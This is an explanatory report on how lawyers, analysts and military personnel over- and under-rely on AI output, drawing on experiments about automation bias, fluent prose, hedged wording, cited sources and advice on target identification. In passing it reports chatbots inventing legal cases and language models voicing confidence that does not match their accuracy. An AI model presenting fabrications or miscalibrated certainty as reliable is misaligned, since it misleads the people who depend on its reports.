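# Calibrating reliance on fluent AI output in law, intelligence analysis and military targeting

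## What it means to rely on AI output to the right degree

Calibrated reliance means acting on a machine's output as far as it is reliable for the task, and no further. The idea comes from research on autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers, and it now matters to lawyers, judges, intelligence analysts and military targeting staff who work with artificial intelligence (AI). Some use large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write prose on request, such as a draft brief or a summary of a long file. Others use decision-support systems, which gather, rank or recommend while a person formally decides. These systems may produce a score, a point on a map or a ranked list of names. Wrong output from either kind of system can look the same as right output, so someone has to decide how much to check.

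### Trust, reliance and two opposite mistakes

The research literature distinguishes trust from reliance, although the two words mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review for engineers, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because time and effort also matter. A lawyer may sincerely tell her colleagues that she does not trust chatbots and still paste a chatbot's case summary into a brief without checking it, because the filing is due in an hour. A survey of how professionals feel about AI is therefore weak evidence of how they use it.

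Over-reliance is following wrong AI output when a feasible check or the person's own judgement would have done better. A lawyer over-relies if he cites a case that a chatbot invented when a minute in a legal database would have shown that no such case exists. Such an invention is usually called a hallucination, which is output that presents invented or misstated content as fact. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct output that would have improved the decision. A lawyer who was once misled by AI output under-relies if he now ignores a research tool's pointer to a real, controlling precedent, and he may lose the motion as a result. Both mistakes are older than AI. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers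 that would have helped them.

Under-reliance is studied less than over-reliance, though *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm. It was the more common error in at least one recent experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which teams could consult two AI systems while answering questions. The teams missed 3.9% of the chances to take correct help, and they abandoned a correct answer because of wrong advice 1.7% of the time. The two rates have different bases, so they do not show which error did more damage, and a question-answering game has no equivalent of a judge's sanction. Both errors were more common when wrong answers agreed. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%. When one system agreed with a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to take the correct help 64.5% of the time.

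*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes two ways of grading reliance. Grading by outcome counts every accepted error as over-reliance in hindsight. Grading by strategy depends on whether the machine was more likely to be right than the person, given what the person could know beforehand. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time at some task and the machine 99.999% of the time. Someone who is unsure and follows the machine has acted sensibly, even if its answer turns out to be wrong. The strategy view seems fairer, but it excuses less in law than it might elsewhere, because a lawyer with a citation in front of her can usually look up the case instead of choosing between her own guess and the machine's.

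Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A lawyer might correctly believe that a chatbot is right nine times in ten on average, without noticing that it is good at summarising a contract she has pasted in and bad at recalling case names. Her trust would be calibrated on average, but she would rely too much on the case names and too little on the summaries.

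### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied it with flight simulators in the 1990s, and two terms from their experiments are still in use. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

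*Automation*, Skitka's final report to the US space agency NASA, describes the experiment in which she, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared the same task with and without a machine's help. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid, an on-screen panel that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid missed six that needed a response and displayed a wrong instruction for another six.

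Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Compared with students who had no aid, those who had it averaged about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and about six fewer on the twelve that it got wrong. A machine can be worth having even when people over-rely on it, and removing the aid would have made these students worse at the job.

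The students underestimated the aid's reliability, yet still followed it more than they should have. They thought it was about 82% reliable, both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave, when the actual figure for each was 94%. Those who felt that it took over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots did no better than undergraduates with a joystick. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When a false fire message appeared, almost all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose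 a fire.

Skitka also tested several remedies with 144 students working alone or in two-person crews. A second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling students they must verify every recommendation or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two errors to students in advance reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, against 3.84 with ordinary training. It had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because nothing reminds students of the lesson when an alert is missing.

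The aid in these cockpit studies displayed short prompts, not prose. People will therefore over-rely on a machine even without fluent prose, and the studies are a better guide to reliance on scores, alerts and map points than to reliance on a well-written memo.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, finds that automation bias persists with current AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. It also finds that evidence of the bias in work with generative AI has accumulated. In a randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they held favourable attitudes towards AI. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people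 must answer for the result. The tendency is well established, but its size in any particular law firm or headquarters is mostly unknown because researchers have few long-term studies and little access to records of real use.

### Fluency as a cue

Unlike the cockpit aid, language models produce fluent text, which is easy to read and understand. People tend to take that ease as a sign of truth or competence, sometimes on very slight grounds. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz that varied only the colours of the type. People judged statements in black on white to be true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, but did not do so for statements in yellow on white, which are harder to read.

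People used to be able to learn quite a lot about a writer from the quality of the writing. A careful, specific document took time to write, but less time for someone who knew the subject. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that carries information because it is hard to fake. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured one such signal on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for small coding jobs. Before language models, a proposal one standard deviation more closely tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26 would have, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply and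 tailoring stopped predicting success. In Galdin and Silbert's model of the same market without the signal, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Something similar seems to have happened in science. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a worse chance among papers with such signs. The study is correlational, its data end in June 2024, and it infers AI use from the wording of abstracts, which will miss authors who edit heavily. But the same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference.

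A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, so readers can no longer use polish to tell the two apart. Those who still treat it as evidence of accuracy are following a rule that once worked. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, call this the fluency trap. When their 81 participants had only the text to judge by, they gave fluent fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and true summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An experiment of that size could miss a modest ability to tell them apart, but is unlikely to miss a strong one.

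*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites work by Martindale and Carpuat in which users of machine translation objected strongly to clumsy output but were much less sensitive to fluent output that did not fully convey the original. Fluent errors lack the clumsiness that makes people look again. Later experiments have measured how much confident wording changes what people believe.

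### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything, and calibrated reliance does not require it. Verification here means checking an output against a source that does not depend on the system that produced it. Whether to do it depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the output is right, q the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L the loss from an uncaught error and c the cost of checking. A person who uses the output unchecked faces an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. A person who checks first pays c, and still faces the errors that slip through, which cost (1 − p) × (1 − q) × L on average. Checking is the cheaper course when

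(1 − p) × q × L > c.

Suppose a citation in a draft brief has a 95% chance of being right. Checking it in a legal database takes $50 of a lawyer's time and catches 98% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $10,000 in sanctions and repair work. The expected saving from checking is 0.05 × 0.98 × $10,000 = $490, which exceeds the $50 cost, so the lawyer should check. Checking remains worthwhile until the chance that a citation is right passes about 99.5%, where the expected saving falls to $50. The figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss and that the check never rejects a correct citation.

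A deadline can raise c, the cost of a check, which is the value of whatever else the lawyer would have done with the time. An hour before filing, that may be repairing the brief's main argument. If ten minutes are then worth $600 to the client, under the rule the lawyer should skip the check. A high volume of output can also raise c. An analyst who can check one output in ten minutes gets through 48 in an eight-hour shift. If 300 arrive, the forty-ninth check requires overtime, a delay or leaving some other duty undone, even though it takes no longer than the first.

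The rule assumes that the output will be used. In the example, an unchecked citation carries an expected loss of $500, so if it adds less than that to the value of the brief, the lawyer is better off leaving it out. Time pressure can be a reason to use less of the machine's output, an option that people under pressure easily overlook.

The value of q also deserves some suspicion. Asking a chatbot whether its own answer is right is a poor check, because the chatbot is not an independent source. Passi and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly locates the Taj Mahal and then, when asked whether it is sure, apologises and places it in Australia. Automatic checks can also perform poorly. Zhang and colleagues scored 200 AI answers by how much support a web search found for their claims, and the score separated false answers from sound ones no better than chance. The checker's own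 skill may also fade. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to find tumours unaided was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced.

The quantity most open to distortion is p, because the lawyer has to estimate it and fluent output distorts her estimate. Suppose a confident, well-organised draft leads her to estimate a 0.999 chance that a citation is right, when the true chance is 0.95. She calculates that a check saves 0.001 × 0.98 × $10,000, or $9.80, which is less than the $50 it costs. Following the rule, she skips a check that was actually worth $490. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people under time pressure or mental load rely more on tone, fluency and length, so the deadline that raises c is also likely to distort the estimate of p.

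The estimate can also be too low. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which labeling a news headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy, even when the headline was true or a person had written it. A reader who lowers p because of the label alone will spend effort on checks that aren't worth it, or throw away good work. A record of how often the system has been right on the same kind of task is a sounder basis for p. Warranted trust also requires such a record, because it must be caused by real evidence of reliability, whatever the output looks like.

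## Experiments on how confident wording changes what people believe

Someone with no record of a system's past performance has to judge from the answer itself how likely it is to be right. Several experiments since 2023 have put people in that position. The researchers knew which answers were right, varied the words or displays around them, and recorded what readers believed and did. Almost all the material was prose from language models, so the results apply more to draft briefs and summaries than to map points or ranked lists.

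### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in the same answers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and researchers can often read those probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, "model confidence" was the probability of the option the model picked. For a short-answer question, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true", which tends to be a better guide than a confidence level the model writes out. "Human confidence" was a reader's estimate of the chance that the answer was right. Readers saw the question and the model's written explanation, but not its probabilities.

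The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its real accuracy and how well the reader's does. To measure the mismatch, the researchers sorted answers into bands by confidence, took the distance between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averaged those distances:

calibration error = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in band − share right in band|

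Zero is perfect. The discrimination gap is about telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score, which statisticians call the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a chatbot answers ten legal questions and gets six right. Its internal probability is 0.8 for five answers, of which four are right, and 0.4 for the other five, of which two are right. Its calibration error is therefore zero. A lawyer reads the answers as ten equally polished paragraphs and gives each an 85% chance of being right. Her calibration error is |0.85 − 0.60| = 0.25, so the calibration gap between her and the chatbot is also 0.25. There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The chatbot's probability is higher for the right answer in 12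 pairs and equal for both answers in 10, so with ties counted as half, its discrimination score is 17/24, or 0.71. The lawyer's score is 0.5, because all her pairs are ties.

If someone told her that the chatbot is right 60% of the time, she could fix her calibration by lowering every estimate to 60%, but she still wouldn't know which answers to check. With time to check five of the ten answers, she would find two of the four errors on average by choosing at random, and three by choosing the answers with the lowest internal probabilities.

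In the actual experiments 301 adults in the United States, recruited online, each judged 40 answers. The 122 who read the models' ordinary explanations produced these results:

| Model and questions | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
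| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities helped distinguish them. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were also far too confident. On the trivia questions, the calibration gap was close to zero, at 0.024, but the discrimination gap was the widest of the three.

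The size of the calibration gap depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a spread of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than a user would normally ask. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who correctly expected 85% from ordinary use would have appeared to overestimate the model's accuracy by 22 points. This problem affects the discrimination result less, because that result depends only on whether participants ranked right answers above wrong ones.

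### Longer explanations and hedged wording

For another 179 participants, the researchers altered the explanations. They told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Statements with no explanation, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", were about nine words long.

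Longer explanations made people more confident without making them more discerning. The Bayes factor for a difference in confidence between long and short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times more likely if length affected confidence than if it did not. For short explanations compared with bare statements, it was above 100. The average discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance.

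Steyvers and colleagues suggest two causes of overconfident explanations. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model that has already produced an answer may also then produce whatever text best fits it. The experiments did not test either idea.

Hedging lowered readers' confidence, whereas length raised it. For all three models, confidence fell with each step from "sure" to "somewhat sure" to "not sure". Some of that drop may come from the content rather than the tone, since the researchers had asked for reasons to doubt the answer. For example, one hedged explanation of a physics problem ended by endorsing a different option.

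Wording can have a large effect even when an answer includes no reasoning. In a simulated trivia game, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with a given phrase. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Phrases that look like synonyms also had very different rates, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each is probably based on about 25 responses, and small differences mean little. Still, a developer who chooses a hedge by intuition can't assume that readers will take it as intended. Intelligence services try to reduce this problem with standard lists of probability words.

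In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar game with bilingual speakers, who saw only the opening words of an answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time. The rate was 66% in English and 79% in Japanese, and people also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", even more than on statements that expressed confidence. Models rarely mention their confidence unless a user asks, so their normal style is close to the one people rely on most.

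Steyvers and colleagues simulated the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's internal probability. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, for example where a "not sure" explanation accompanied a low probability. Readers' discrimination scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and calibration error fell for all three models. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high probability to give good results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the discrimination score for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still above the 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

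Matching the wording to the model's confidence gave participants better beliefs, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to replace it. A lawyer who doubted a case, by contrast, could look it up.

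### When hedges do not follow the truth

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges that were assigned at random and so carried no information about whether an answer was right. The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

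Participants who saw AI answers without hedges agreed with the system 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges cut agreement to 74.8% and raised accuracy to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. People who saw no AI answers were right 74.2% of the time, so first-person hedges mostly reversed the loss of accuracy that the system had caused.

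The overall gain conceals a cost. The researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, in an analysis they had not planned in advance:

| Type of hedge | Participants' accuracy when the system was right | Participants' accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% without hedge, 89.2% with | 43.6% without hedge, 52.0% with |
| Impersonal | 94.8% without hedge, 83.1% with | 32.8% without hedge, 48.0% with |

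Random hedging helped here because half of the system's answers were wrong, which made general caution a good policy. If a system were right 90% of the time and readers reacted to hedges in the same way, putting an impersonal hedge on every answer would lose 0.9 × 11.7 points on the right answers and gain 0.1 × 15.2 points on the wrong ones, a net loss of about nine points. A first-person hedge on every answer would lose about two. Hedging that doesn't track whether answers are right can therefore help only if the system is wrong often enough. With a fairly accurate system, it mainly produces under-reliance.

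Even a fairly good warning might achieve little. If the same 90%-accurate system put an impersonal hedge on 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, readers would correct about 12 more errors and abandon about 11 more right answers in every 1,000. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since people who learned that the hedges were informative would respond to them more strongly. It also counts every mistake equally, although an invented case in a court filing does far more harm than a needless search. If a hedge prompts a lawyer to check a right answer instead of dropping it, she loses only the time spent checking.

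Models' own hedges seem to be somewhere between random and useful. Rathi and colleagues prompted models to express certainty or doubt. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, and about 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong. Two smaller Llama models were no more accurate when they used strong wording. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that nobody should present confident wording as a calibrated probability without first validating it for the specific task.

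### Explanations, contradictions and sources

Models usually give reasons for an answer, and many now attach links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of the two. Each of 308 participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. It was right half the time, though participants did not know this. The researchers varied whether its answer came with an explanation and whether it came with three clickable sources. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search for themselves. They agreed with Theta at these rates:

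| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

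When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, which reversed much of that benefit. But the explanation also raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points. At those rates, if a system is right more than about 57% of the time, people would give more correct answers overall with sources and an explanation than with sources alone. An institution that fears one bad error more than several missed opportunities might still prefer the sources alone.

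Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and had supplied sources, 37.0% of those who clicked gave the right answer, compared with 24.2% of those who did not. People who click may be more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference, and most people stayed with the wrong answer even after clicking. Participants were also more confident in their final answers when a wrong answer came with sources than when it came on its own (5.43 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale). All of these sources were real and relevant. Links that lead nowhere, or to pages that don't support the claim, could do harm if readers treat them as evidence without opening them.

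Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The comparison rests on only three flawed explanations, which arose by accident, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

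### Uncertainty displays and observed errors

A newer approach displays a model's uncertainty as numbers or highlighting. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or each word shaded by the probability the model gave it.

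None of the displays made people more accurate. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for each reasoning step left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. The estimated chance that a participant would click a link fell from 55.7% to 31.8%, and the chance of a web search fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that readers used the scores to judge reliability instead of consulting outside sources. The displays differed in graphics and scoring method as well as level of detail, so detail may not be the only cause. Even so, an institution that adds step scores to encourage checking could reduce it.

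Even a record of past errors helps only if people use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams and failures on hard ones, although the researchers had expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more.

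Participants bid less when the tool's record was worse, but only slightly. A risk-neutral person who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids dropped by 6 cents, and they were lowest relative to the tool's value when it was most reliable. Some of this may be ordinary caution about losing money, or participants' doubt about their own skill, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves.

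### From paid volunteers to professionals

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public working online for a few dollars. In the studies of wording, explanations and uncertainty displays, they generally earned the same whether or not they were right. But a lawyer who files a false citation may be sanctioned, and a targeting officer's mistake may kill someone. Higher stakes should make people check more, but professionals also work under deadlines and have far more text to read. Experience also did not protect the airline pilots in the simulator from a false fire message.

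Expertise should help in some cases. A tax lawyer will probably notice a misstatement of tax law however confidently a chatbot words it, whereas the participants in these experiments mostly faced questions they could not answer unaided. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were no better at judging the model's answers, but laypeople's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor measure of what professional training would do. Expertise helps less when the chatbot cites a plausible case name that the lawyer has never seen.

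The tasks also differ. Most participants judged a single short answer, while a legal memo or intelligence summary may contain dozens of claims, some sound and some not. Readers cannot tell from one hedge at the top of such a document which claims to check.

The models in the wording experiments are also old. Even the 2026 study of uncertainty displays used GPT-4o mini, which is far weaker than current models. Better models make fewer errors, so readers' high confidence is more often justified, and the calibration gap may shrink or even reverse. There is less reason to expect the discrimination gap to close by itself, because the remaining errors may be as well written as the rest of the text. The trivia results fit this pattern, showing a small calibration gap and a large discrimination gap, but they come from one model and one kind of question. For a law firm or headquarters, the direction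 of these effects is therefore better evidence than their size.

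## Experiments on identifying military threats with AI advice

Armed forces have mistakenly killed people by trusting machines too much and by trusting them too little. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

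Several experiments have since tried to measure these errors. The AI advice in them is mostly just a label, such as "enemy" or "friendly", so the results apply more to target lists and map points than to written intelligence assessments.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only urban adults. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. After each first answer, a "team member" offered a recommendation, and participants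 could keep their answer or change it.

The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. In some rounds participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

Afterwards, participants answered questions about their background in AI, which the researchers combined into an index from 0 to 1. Familiarity, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI, counted for two-fifths. So did experience, which covered programming and the use of applications that people recognised as AI. Knowledge counted for only a fifth, because just 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The researchers' model gave these chances that someone would change an answer after advice from the AI:

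| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with the least background tended to avoid the AI's advice, people with a moderate amount over-relied on it, and people with the most relied on it about as much as they should. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

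The rates in the table include people who changed their answers because they took correct advice, so they are not error rates. They also can't be used to tell avoidance from good judgement, because people at the two ends of the index changed their answers at similar rates. In the model, the log-odds of changing an answer at background score b are a constant plus 1.289b − 1.547b², which peaks at b = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The 16% in the last row is for a score of 1, but the highest score anyone obtained was 0.86, where the same equation gives about 19%, almost the same as the 20% for people with no background.

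Among participants who did badly in the practice rounds, the share of answer changes that corrected an error instead of creating one rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This supports the claim that the most experienced participants were more selective. The claim that the middle group over-relied has weaker support, because it is based on how often they changed their answers and not on how often those changes were wrong.

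People who had failed every practice round changed their answers more than 25% of the time when given AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by about 1.7.

### Random advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated drone mission with 12 destinations. At each destination, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. After a robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered and rated their confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

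The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it could not process the images at all. It disagreed with participants in half the trials, whether or not they were right. Participants did not learn during the simulation whether any answer was right. To make the task feel serious, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

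| | Undergraduates in a laboratory | US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversals of identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversals of the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

These falls in accuracy are for the trials in which the robot disagreed. People almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed with it, so accuracy across all 12 trials fell by roughly half as much, about nine points for the students and twelve for the online group.

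The robot's agreement also raised people's confidence in their answers by about 16 points in both experiments, although it agreed at random, so its agreement was no evidence that they were right. People who changed their answers when the robot disagreed had been less confident at the start. Among the students, their initial confidence averaged 49%, compared with 66% for those who kept their answers. Participants were also less willing to abandon a judgement that the people below were civilians than one that they were enemies.

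The robot's human-like manner had little effect on how often participants changed their identifications. Whether the students met a life-sized robot with a moving face and body or a projection of it had no detectable effect on their decisions. Online, participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications when an animated humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a plain machine with the same conversational speech disagreed, and 65.1% when the machine gave its verdicts in a text box. Most of the influence therefore came from the disagreement itself. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their identifications more often, and the online group rated it as better at the task than themselves.

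Random advice is a clean test of unwarranted influence because it contains no information about the target. If people move towards it, they can't be responding to its accuracy. A fielded system is usually right, however, and then the same behaviour may be sensible. Let h be the person's accuracy and m the machine's, and suppose that their errors are independent. When they disagree on a two-way question, the chance that the machine is right is

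m(1 − h) ÷ [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)].

When a person who is right 72% of the time disagrees with a machine that answers at random, the machine is right in only 28% of cases. A machine with 90% accuracy would be right in 78% of disagreements. If the person deferred to that machine in a random 58% of disagreements, they would be right in only 55% of all disagreements, compared with 78% if they always deferred. Deferring in 58% of disagreements is therefore over-reliance on the random machine and under-reliance on the accurate one.

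Participants could hardly tell whether their robot was accurate. A robot with 90% accuracy would have disagreed with such a person about four times in 12 instead of six, which is a weak clue. Participants could reasonably have assumed that the researchers had supplied a working robot. The experiments still show that people will let a machine strongly influence their decisions without any record of its performance, even when it has told them it can be wrong.

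### Cadets, trainee officers and soldiers

All of these participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently from them. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

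Cadets followed a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the AI was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Civilians changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases.

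Kahn and colleagues suggest that training in AI and decision-making may explain the difference, though they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. People who can identify the aircraft themselves have less reason to follow bad advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality and sex, and the civilians had taken part in 2022.

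AI background did not significantly predict the cadets' errors, but the model included only a straight-line relation, so background could still have a curved relation to reliance. The cadets' average background score was 0.41, close to the peak of the earlier curve, yet they changed their answers about half as often as the civilians. This comparison is loose because the two studies weighted the index differently, but it suggests that someone's general background in AI is a poor guide to how they will use it in a task they know well.

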